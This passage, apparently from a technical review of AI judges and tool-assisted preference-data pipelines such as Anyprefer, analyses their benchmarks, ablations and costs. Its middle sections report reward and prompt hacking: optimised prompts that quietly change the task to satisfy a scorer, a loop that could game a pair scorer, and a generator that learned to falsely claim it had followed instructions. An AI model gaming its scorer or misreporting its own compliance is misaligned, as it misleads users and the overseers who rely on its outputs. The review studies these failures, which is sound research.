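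The loop depends on its invented answers being correct. If a model writes a question about the year of Curie's first Nobel Prize and wrongly gives 1911 as the answer, the revised prompt has to produce 1911 before the loop can continue. For harder subjects, Yu and colleagues had three model reviewers check each question and kept only the questions all three approved. However, reviewers trained on similar text might all accept the same wrong date.

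PrefPO, Prompt Duel Optimizer and SIPDO all improved a generator's answers, but their experiments measured task performance and did not build preference pairs or train a model on them. A prompt that makes 95% of answers correct would do very well in any of these experiments, but it would supply few wrong answers for the dispreferred side of a pair. To adapt the methods, a developer would have to score whole batches of responses by how often they contain a good pair. SIPDO's increasingly difficult queries could be especially useful, because they lower accuracy back into the range where batches contain both correct and wrong answers.

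Written feedback can also improve individual responses without changing the prompt. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic model to comment on a response, which the generator then rewrites. If a comparison favours the new version, the two versions form a preference pair for DPO. They should differ mainly in the flaws the critic identified, which is the narrow contrast that Anyprefer's pair scorer checks for. With this training, Qwen3 8B's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

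Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote comments that looked better but led to little extra improvement on average. Larger generators improved more from the same comments. If this holds for prompts, a sophisticated revision may be wasted on generators as small as those in Anyprefer.

### Revising one prompt or both

Zhou and colleagues compared using the pair score to revise the generator's prompt alone, the judge's prompt alone, both independently, and both jointly. The table also includes a version with tools but no feedback. VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about medical scans, while ScienceQA and VizWiz contain questions about ordinary images. "Closed" questions have a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no. METEOR measures how closely a generated X-ray report matches the wording of a reference report.

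| Prompts revised | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, closed | X-ray reports (METEOR) | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.65 | 65.17 | 17.13 | 70.3 | 53.6 |
| Generator's only | 66.20 | 65.36 | 17.99 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| Judge's only | 68.71 | 67.48 | 19.60 | 68.0 | 53.2 |
| Both, independently | 70.21 | 68.37 | 23.74 | 69.2 | 53.5 |
| Both, jointly | 72.06 | 70.39 | 29.66 | 70.9 | 54.0 |

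On the medical tasks, revising the judge's prompt helped more than revising the generator's. On ordinary images, revising only the generator's prompt or only the judge's gave worse results on all nine benchmarks than using no feedback. Revising both prompts independently beat no feedback on four of the nine, and revising them jointly beat it on all nine.

The score on VQA-RAD may have fallen from 67.65 to 66.20 because the better generator prompt made all five responses to some yes-or-no questions correct. The preferred responses in the medical application are reference answers, so the prompt can't improve them, and when all five generated responses are correct, DPO lowers the probability of a correct answer. The same revision helped slightly on reports and open questions, where a response has more room to be worse than the reference. But it also helped slightly on SLAKE's closed questions,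 where this explanation predicts a fall, and the 1.45-point difference on VQA-RAD could also be chance.

Joint revision might work best partly because the two prompts have to fit each other. If the generator's new prompt makes every response name a field, the judge's old prompt may not specify how much a wrong field should count. Still, it is unclear what "jointly" adds. Anyprefer's algorithm has no step in which one revision takes account of the other, and the paper doesn't explain how independent revision differs.

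The comparison may also be uneven. The figures for joint revision are identical to those after three cycles of training, and the paper doesn't state how many cycles the other versions had. After one cycle, joint revision scored 70.96 on VQA-RAD, slightly above independent revision, and 67.40 on SLAKE, about a point below. On the nine image benchmarks, it led on five and trailed on four. If the other versions had only one cycle, most of the apparent advantage of joint revision comes from longer training. The result supports revising both prompts over revising one, but provides little evidence about how to coordinate them.

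### Prompts that satisfy the scorer

A revised prompt can raise the score without producing better responses. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, and they looked for it in 148 requests with explicit rules, such as a minimum number of sentences. In 20 attempts at each request, GPT-4o had broken at least one rule. Each method had to rewrite the requests so that responses would always follow the original rules. TextGrad succeeded on 84.5% and PrefPO on 82.4%.

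Many of the rewritten prompts changed the task. In one, *TextGrad* turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". Others lowered a word limit from 300 to 200, or banned words that the original allowed. GPT-4.1, which judged the prompts for hacking, flagged 86% of *TextGrad*'s and 37% of PrefPO's.

The classifier also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which nobody had optimised. If it wrongly flags clean prompts at that rate and misses no hacks, the two methods' true hacking rates are about 84% and 28%. No person checked the classifications, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either figure.

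Responses to the hacked prompts can still satisfy the original rules, and asking for 65 sentences leaves a sensible margin if the model tends to miscount. But the extra sentences are a problem because the user didn't ask for them and the rule doesn't penalise them. If such a response enters the preference data as the preferred answer to the original request, DPO trains the generator to write too many sentences.

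Singhal and colleagues suspect that PrefPO hacks less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes have fewer chances to build up. Adding an instruction to change the prompt as little as possible lowered the hacking rate further, to 31%, but success on the original rules dropped to 75.7%.

Anyprefer's pair scorer can be gamed in a different way. It rewards pairs that differ in one clear mistake, and the easiest way to get them might be a prompt that tells the generator to make mistakes, such as "Answer in one sentence, and sometimes give a wrong year" (an invented example). The pairs would score well, but DPO would then train the generator to avoid errors that it seldom makes when it answers normally.

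Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to pass a bad pair by mistake, which is how a 10% chance per attempt grew to 41% over five attempts in the earlier example. Revision can make this worse, because each new prompt moves towards what the scorer rates highly. If the chance per attempt rises by 5 percentage points with every revision, from 10% to 30%, the chance that a bad pair passes within five attempts becomes 68%.

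A cap on attempts limits how many bad pairs pass. In an invented example with 1,000 queries, the generator can produce a good pair for 800 of them, and each attempt has a 0.6 probability of yielding a good pair that passes. For the other 200, every pair is bad, and each has a 0.1 probability of passing.

| Maximum attempts | Good pairs accepted | Bad pairs accepted | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
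| 1 | 480 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 749 | 54 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 792 | 82 | 9.4% |
| No limit | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |

Going from three attempts to five adds 43 good pairs and 28 bad ones. A cap of two or three seems sensible here.

A scorer from another model family is a second safeguard. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 both to guide the search and to score the final answers from 1 to 5, so their prompts might have suited only Llama's way of scoring. They had four other models score the same answers. Their prompts beat those of an earlier label-free method by 0.18 points with Llama as judge, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The improvement therefore wasn't due only to Llama's way of scoring. All five judges could still favour the same style, and Wu and colleagues warn that their method may favour whatever style its judge scores highly.

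Human labels that the loop never uses can reveal a shared preference. Wu and colleagues asked ten people to compare 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's choice. For preference data, people could label a random sample of accepted pairs without seeing the scores. Comparing pairs that passed at the first attempt with those that needed several would be especially useful. If the pairs that needed several attempts are clearly worse, the loop is probably exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

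### Labels that don't depend on the judge's scores

Another way to deal with a fallible scorer is to label pairs without it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for the pairs that train its judge. It updates the weights of three models, a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge, and leaves prompts unchanged. The Challenger writes tasks and is rewarded when the Solver scores badly on them. The Solver is rewarded when the Judge scores its answers highly, and it trains on the tasks where the Judge's scores vary most. Those tasks provide the spread among responses that a good generator prompt would aim for.

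The Judge learns from two kinds of pair, and the way each response was made decides which one counts as better:

- The Solver's answer is preferred to the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer such tasks.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks is preferred to one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

An answer can't earn a better label by pleasing the Judge, as it can in Anyprefer or in the self-rewarding loop.

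The system started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It outscored R-Zero, an earlier method that also writes its own tasks, by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. It also kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. When Chu and colleagues froze the Judge in the smaller system, the final scores were 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones, so updating the Judge contributed a good part of the gain. The "zero" in the system's name is only partly accurate, because the Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data.

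Labels made this way can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two responses in each pair. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answer, or about 54% overall if the two kinds of pair were equally common. Splitting a task up doesn't help a model that can't yet solve the parts. Claude's agreement with the labels favouring the assembled answer passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while its agreement with those favouring the Solver over the Challenger fell to about 66%.

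Chu and colleagues conclude that the Judge always had one reliable kind of pair to learn from. But during the first three rounds it also learned from the unreliable kind, and it might work better to leave those pairs out until an outside check supports them. The Solver still trains on the Judge's scores, so it can exploit any weakness that the Judge's training hasn't yet corrected.

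## Whether the preference data improve

Tools and revised prompts are worth using only if the resulting preference pairs train a better generator. To find out, a developer can have a model rate the pairs, have people check the labels, or train a generator on the pairs and test it.

A model's rating is the weakest evidence of improvement. A model can rate every pair in a large dataset, but its ratings reflect only its own preferences, and they become circular if the same model has already filtered the data. Suppose a scorer gives each score from 1 to 10 equally often, for reasons unrelated to a pair's value for training. The full dataset will average 5.5, and a dataset that keeps only the pairs scoring at least 7 will average 8.5 when the same scorer rates it again, but the filtered dataset won't train a better generator.

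People can catch mistakes that the judge and the pair scorer share, but they also miss some, like the annotators who overlooked planted errors in long factual answers. People who check only whether the better response came first may approve a pair in which both answers are false.

Training a generator on the preference data tests what the developer cares about, so this result should count the most. But a higher score can also come from a stronger judge, more pairs or more rounds of training, and the score reflects only the skills tested. If an AI judge marks the test, its biases also affect the result.

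### Anyprefer's gains on text

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on preference pairs from three versions of Anyprefer. In the simplest version, GPT-4o judged the responses without tools or feedback. The second added tools, and the full system also added feedback. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, on ARC (multiple-choice questions in school science) and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with reference answers. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses.

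| Test | Untrained | GPT-4o alone | With tools | With tools and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.44 | 30.10 | 37.53 | 38.14 |
| ARC-Easy | 74.33 | 78.16 | 78.70 | 80.26 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.68 | 62.37 | 63.40 | 64.68 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.20 | 3.99 | 18.96 | 19.25 |

The tools made a large difference on GSM8K and AlpacaEval and a small one on ARC. Feedback added little on any test. Its gain of 0.61 points on GSM8K amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and two equally good models could easily differ by three points by chance.

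The paper's headline improvement for text, 18.55%, is the relative rise in the average of the three accuracy tests, from 51.5 to 61.0. About 57% of that rise came from training on pairs that GPT-4o had judged unaided, 31% from the tools and 12% from feedback. Most of the gain therefore came from a small model learning from a much stronger judge.

The AlpacaEval results are odd. Training on GPT-4o's unaided judgements made the generator slightly worse than the untrained model, and giving GPT-4o tools then multiplied the generator's win rate by almost five. Web search seems unlikely to have done that on general instructions. The other text tool, the reward model, is a more likely cause, because it was trained to predict which responses raters like, and AlpacaEval's judge measures much the same thing.

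The reward model may also explain the gain on GSM8K, since a web search rarely helps with school arithmetic unless it finds a published solution. Zhou and colleagues did not test the two tools separately, so the text results could come entirely from combining two judges, with no help from search.

### Images, X-rays and robots

For the other three applications, the full system was trained for three rounds, but the number of rounds for the versions without feedback is again unknown. The table below averages the detailed results and shows the full system after one round and after three. The image row uses the benchmark scaling that reproduces the paper's averages.

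| Application | Untrained | GPT-4o alone | With tools | Full system, one round | Full system, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images (nine scores) | 67.2 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Medical images (ten scores) | 23.4 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Robot control (% of attempts that succeeded) | 27.5 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 32.0 | 43.5 |

If the version with tools but no feedback also had three rounds, feedback added 0.8 points on natural images and 5.4 on medical images. If it had only one, it should be compared with the full system after one round, which reduces the gains to 0.1 and 2.4 points. This is less of a problem for the text results, because the full system's 38.14 on GSM8K is its score after one round (it reached 41.32 after three).

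On natural images, even the full system's gain is modest. The self-rewarding baseline, in which LLaVA judged its own responses, averaged 68.2, slightly above the version with GPT-4o as an unaided judge, so a stronger judge evidently doesn't guarantee better training data. Training the same generator on VLFeedback, an existing dataset of 80,000 pairs, lowered its average to 65.9, so Anyprefer's pairs were at least better than VLFeedback's.

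Six of the ten medical scores measure how closely a generated X-ray report matches the wording of a reference report, and these account for 69% of the apparent gain from feedback. The preferred responses are themselves reference answers, so part of the gain may come from the generator learning to write like the references without reading scans any better. The gain can't all come from this, because a self-rewarding baseline that also used reference answers as preferred responses reached only 11.83 on METEOR, one of the wording measures, compared with 29.66 for the full system. Accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers also rose by four to five points when feedback was added to the tools.

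For robot control, an image model locates the objects and GPT-4o writes cost functions for the path, the grasp and any collisions. Zhou and colleagues ran each version 50 times on each of four tasks in a simulator. The robot succeeded in 64 of 200 attempts with neither tools nor feedback, 74 with tools alone and 87 with both. Chance could explain either increase alone, but it is a less likely explanation for the total increase of 23.

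In the robot results, however, the version with neither tools nor feedback has the same figures as the full system after one round. All eight match, two for each task (grasping the object and completing the task). Two different systems are unlikely to match so exactly, so the paper may report the same run under both names. If it does, it's unclear which system produced the run, and the ablation has no reliable baseline.

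### How much of the gain comes from feedback

Zhou and colleagues credit feedback with an average improvement of 21.51% across the four applications. Their own summary table doesn't support this. It gives average scores with neither component, with tools, and with both:

| Application | Neither | Tools | Tools and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 56.88 | 59.88 | 61.03 |
| Natural images | 67.90 | 68.82 | 69.61 |
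| Medical images | 23.35 | 25.24 | 30.60 |
| Robot control | 28.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

Using both tools and feedback instead of neither raises the scores by 7.3%, 2.5%, 31.0% and 44.6%, an average of 21.4%. That is close to the published figure, but it reflects their combined effect. Adding feedback to tools alone raises the scores by an average of 14.3%.

The summary table also has two inconsistencies with the detailed results. Its medical figure of 23.35 for the version with neither component is the average of the untrained generator. The ablated system actually averaged 24.73, so the tools improved the medical average by 2.1%, not 8.1%. The robot figures don't match either, since the detailed success rates average 32.0, 37.0 and 43.5. Using the detailed results throughout gives smaller effects for feedback:

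| Change | From the summary table | From the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Adding tools | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Adding feedback to tools | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Adding both | 21.4% | 17.4% |

Even the 10.5% average is misleading. Feedback improved scores by less than 2% on text and natural images. Nearly all the rest of the improvement comes from medical images and robots, where baseline scores are low, so a gain of a few points is a large percentage. The number of training rounds in those two areas is also uncertain.

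### What people and models made of the pairs

Zhou and colleagues also had people check the judge on 200 hand-picked natural-image examples, 100 made with tools and feedback and 100 made without. The judge was right 89.6% of the time on the examples made with tools and feedback, and 67.2% on the others. One right-or-wrong verdict per example would give whole percentages, so the evaluators may have marked each example's five responses separately.

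The gap is large, but the two groups contain different examples, and one group may be easier. Feedback removes pairs that the pair scorer rejects, which could produce a gap even if the judge never improved. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of clear examples and 50% of unclear ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its accuracy is 70%, but if filtering removes nine tenths of the unclear examples, accuracy on the remainder rises to 86%. Filtering could also lower accuracy, because the pair scorer favours responses that differ only slightly. Having both versions judge the same responses would have shown whether the judge improved.

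Over three rounds, the pair scorer's average score rose along with the generator's performance, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the score is reliable. But a better generator writes better preferred responses, which raise the score whether or not the scorer can recognise a useful pair. One could test the scorer properly by splitting the pairs from a single round into high-scoring and low-scoring halves and training a generator on each.

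People also rated 800 pairs from Anyprefer-V1. A pair counted as satisfactory if the preferred response was correct and the dispreferred one was not. The raters were generally satisfied, and they placed most pairs in the middle range of difficulty. Their satisfaction is useful evidence against a serious flaw in the labels, but it can't show that Anyprefer's pairs are better than those in other datasets, because the raters saw no pairs from them.

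GPT-4o scored 200 examples each from Anyprefer-V1 and two other datasets, VLFeedback and Orca. Anyprefer-V1 scored highest, but this result is close to circular because GPT-4o had already filtered Anyprefer-V1's text pairs, and apparently its image pairs too.

Zhou and colleagues measured diversity by converting examples into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculating how evenly they spread in different directions. The resulting condition number, which is lower when the spread is more even, was 1,390 for Anyprefer-V1 and 1,561 for VLFeedback. But Anyprefer-V1 combines ordinary text, photographs, X-rays and robot movements, so it would probably be more varied than a dataset of image questions even without feedback.

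### Other generators trained with tool-assisted judges

RewardAgent provides a cleaner training comparison. Peng and colleagues started with Zephyr 7B, a small open model that had not yet had preference training. They had RewardAgent and its base reward model, ArmoRM, score the same responses. For each judge, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained Zephyr on those pairs with DPO.

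One set of responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses from various models to each query. For the other set, Zephyr itself wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 queries. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, while IFEval and CELLO test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The average also includes two sets of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

| Responses | Labels | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | Average of six tests |
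|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 50.5 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 50.8 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 51.4 |
| Zephyr's own | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 49.3 |
| Zephyr's own | RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 53.1 |

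When the labeled responses were Zephyr's own, RewardAgent's labels gave better results than ArmoRM's on every test. On TriviaQA, training on ArmoRM's labels lowered Zephyr's score by 3.2 points, while training on RewardAgent's raised it by only 0.5. Fact-checking helped here mainly by preventing preference training from damaging the model's recall of facts.

The results on UltraFeedback are more mixed. Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's labels consistently outperformed the original GPT-4 labels, but they did worse on CELLO and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where they scored 5.8 out of 10 against 6.0 for the GPT-4 labels. They also did slightly worse than ArmoRM's labels on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

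This experiment keeps the queries, responses and generator fixed, which Anyprefer's ablations don't clearly do. But RewardAgent differs from ArmoRM in more than its tools, because it also adds judgments from two more language models. By default, its fact-checker relies on what a model learned in training, not on a search engine. Isolating the effect of the tools would require training Zephyr on labels from ArmoRM combined with a plain score from one of those two models. Peng and colleagues measured the accuracy of that combination but didn't use it for training.

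OpenRM, which searches Wikipedia and scientific papers, is a better test of search. Hu and colleagues had OpenRM and RM-R1, a judge without tools, choose preferred and dispreferred responses from UltraFeedback. They then trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the pairs with DPO.

| Generator | Labels | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 32.2 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| | RM-R1 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 43.7 |
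| | OpenRM | 34.0 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| | RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| | OpenRM | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 |

Training on OpenRM's labels gave better results than training on RM-R1's in five of the six comparisons, by about one point on average. The exception is the 7B model on TriviaQA, where OpenRM's labels produced no gain and RM-R1's added 1.3 points. TriviaQA tests facts, so search should have helped there if it improved the data mainly by catching false facts. The two judges also learned from different data, so the overall lead may have little to do with search. Labelling with OpenRM's search switched off would be a useful control, though OpenRM would be at a disadvantage because it learned to rely on search.

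To test Themis, the oldest of these systems, Li and colleagues trained Vicuna 7B by reinforcement learning, with rewards from either Themis or an ordinary reward model. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a reference text. Perplexity was 8.14 before reinforcement learning, 8.10 after training with the ordinary reward model and 7.88 after training with Themis. But perplexity is a poor guide to whether an answer is true, since a model can predict the wording of a correct solution fairly well and still get the number wrong.

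People also compared responses to 200 prompts and preferred the generator trained with Themis. Li and colleagues report a win rate of 32% in one place and +32% in another, so that generator may have won 32% of comparisons, with many ties, or led by 32 percentage points. The training queries came from the dataset built around Themis's tools, which favours Themis. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

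Liu and Wang report that ReVeR, whose judge can run Python, gave better overall results than 8B judges that compare responses in pairs. This held for training with both DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses for scoring above their group's average. The advantage was clearest on following instructions.

### Training without running the code

A judge's verdict on a program may be useful in training even if the judge doesn't run the program. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, trained Qwen3 8B to write scripts that install whatever a software project needs to run. Running every script during training would require many isolated containers (similar projects have used up to 512 at once), so GPT-4.1 instead read each script and predicted what would happen if it were run.

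The judge predicts whether the script will finish without an error and how many imported packages will still be missing. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if there is no script} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge predicts an error} \\ \max(1 - n/100,\ 0) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the predicted number of import problems. A script with ten predicted problems gets 0.9, even though the project would fail the main benchmark's test, which allows none. Partial credit of this kind gives the generator something to learn from before it can solve a task completely.

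The final evaluation ran the scripts instead of predicting their outcomes. On Repo2Run, which contains 420 Python projects, the untrained model succeeded on 32 within five attempts. Reinforcement learning with the judge's predicted outcomes raised this to 77, so the predictions were accurate enough to improve the model considerably.

Real execution also helped in a different part of the training. Kovrigin and colleagues had Qwen3 32B write scripts, kept those that ran without an error, and trained the 8B model to imitate 2,500 of them. This alone raised the 8B model's count to 98. Adding reinforcement learning with the judge brought it to 103, just below GPT-5's 106. The 32B model's own count was only 71, so the 8B model did more than copy its average ability. The filter probably helped by removing scripts that failed.

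*PIPER* doesn't use preference pairs, and it doesn't compare a judge's predictions with real execution as sources of reward. Its results do suggest that, for code, a developer could save resources by running programs only to build a clean starting dataset and relying on a judge afterwards. The training may narrow the range of tasks the model can do. On Terminal-Bench, which has 80 varied command-line tasks, the untrained model solved eight, the model with both kinds of training solved four, and the model trained by imitation alone solved two.

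### Whether more accurate labels train a better model

The evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the generator trained on its labels, though accuracy is much easier to measure. In the earlier experiment, a slightly less accurate reward model trained a better generator. RewardAgent provides another example.

On the three benchmarks for judges, the version of RewardAgent used for training was 6.7 points more accurate than ArmoRM. Zephyr's average was 3.8 points higher after training on RewardAgent's labels than after training on ArmoRM's when the responses were Zephyr's own, but only 0.6 points higher when they came from UltraFeedback. The judges were the same in both cases, so the responses must have affected how much the better labels helped.

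One possible reason is that Zephyr's own responses contain the mistakes Zephyr tends to make, so a correct label on them applies directly to its behaviour. Another is that there were eight responses per query instead of four, which gives a flawed judge more chances to pick one that looks good but is wrong. If one response in ten has such a flaw, a batch of four contains at least one 34% of the time and a batch of eight 57% of the time. The two sets also differ in size, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

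OpenRM's lead also shrank between the labels and the trained generators. It agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1, but this 6.3-point lead fell to about one point in the trained generators. Even the agreement rates are hard to interpret, because the original labels came from GPT-4 and contain its mistakes.

Liu and Wang found a more serious case of an accurate judge failing to improve the generator. They used GRPO to train a generator with the most accurate of the judges that compare responses in pairs using a rubric. The trained generator claimed in its responses to have followed the instructions, and it did worse on IFEval than before training.

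A judge that accepts false claims such as "This answer contains exactly 100 words" can still score well on a test of accuracy on fixed pairs, because ordinary responses rarely end with such claims. But once a few false claims receive high scores, reinforcement learning makes them more common. The claim has no effect on a program that counts the words. This may be the strongest argument for using tools in training, since they can remove an easy way to raise the score even if they hardly change accuracy on a benchmark.

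DPO on a fixed set of pairs makes this less likely, since the generator can't adapt to the judge during training. But Anyprefer collects new pairs after every round, so a false claim that the judge prefers in one round can appear more often in the next.

### The cost of a pair

The computation used to improve labels could instead produce more of them. In each round, Anyprefer calls a large model at least three times, to merge the tool results, judge the responses and score the pair. If the pair fails, rewriting the two prompts takes perhaps two more calls. If 60% of pairs pass in each round, an accepted pair takes 1.67 rounds on average, which means about 6.3 calls to a large model and 8.3 responses from the generator. A plain judge needs one call and five responses for each pair.

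For a dataset of 58,000 pairs, that is roughly 367,000 calls instead of 58,000, not counting tools. Search can add many more: if a fact-checker splits each of five responses into ten claims and searches up to three times for each, a single round can take up to 150 searches. RewardAgent's narrower fact-checking avoids most of these searches, and Peng and colleagues note that it runs on small open models and costs far less than labelling with GPT-4. Tools take time as well as money, and Li and colleagues point out that the delay depends on the network and each tool's speed.

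Whether tools are worth their extra cost depends on the kind of error they remove. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, roughly three times as many pairs will make up for it. At one sixth of the price per label, the plain judge is then the better buy, provided that the developer has enough queries and can afford the additional training. Extra labels don't correct errors that come from a judge's false belief, so outside evidence is worth paying for in those cases.

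A sensible compromise is to use tools only where they are likely to change the label. A developer could have a judge without tools label everything, then have a tool-assisted judge relabel a small random sample of each type of query. If the tool-assisted judge reverses 15% of labels on recent events and 1% on requests for poems, and people confirm that most of the reversals are right, the developer should spend the tool budget on queries about recent events.

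### A fair test

The published experiments change several things at once. To find out which part of a system like Anyprefer works, one could train copies of the same generator on pairs from six versions, all starting from the same queries:

| Version | Evidence for the judge | If the pair scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Keep it |
| 2 | Web search | Keep it |
| 3 | A reward model's score | Keep it |
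| 4 | Both | Keep it |
| 5 | Both | Sample again with the same prompts |
| 6 | Both | Revise the prompts and sample again |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show the effect of search, which Anyprefer's text results can't separate from the effect of the reward model. Comparing versions 5 and 6 would show whether revision does more than give the generator extra attempts. Both need the same limit on attempts, and a query that fails in one version should count as a failure rather than be dropped, since dropping the hardest queries could make a version look better. A seventh version with feedback but no outside evidence would show whether feedback depends on tools.

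Every version should have the same number of training rounds. It would also help to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of pairs to see whether the pairs are better, and once with equal spending to see whether they are worth the price. With equal spending, the money saved in version 1 could pay for labeling more queries or judging each one several times.

The human check should have people label one random sample of responses without knowing which version produced a verdict, and every version's judge should rank the same responses. This avoids the main weakness of the comparison between 67.2% and 89.6%. People should also label a sample of the accepted pairs, since a judge can be accurate on average while the feedback loop selects for the pairs it ranked wrongly.

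The trained generators need tests that are not scored by an AI judge, such as mathematics problems and factual questions, along with blind human comparisons for open-ended writing. The tests must also be large enough to detect small differences. With 1,319 problems and an accuracy near 38%, the margin of error on the difference between two generators is almost four points either way, and narrowing it to two points would take about 4,500 problems. Asking both generators the same questions and comparing their answers question by question narrows the margin further. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same pairs can end with different scores.

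The judge should be a current model. The strongest ones already judge nearly all JudgeBench pairs correctly, so search can correct few of their labels on similar questions. Search may still help with events after the model's training, private documents and obscure facts, so the queries should include enough of each to measure the effect separately.
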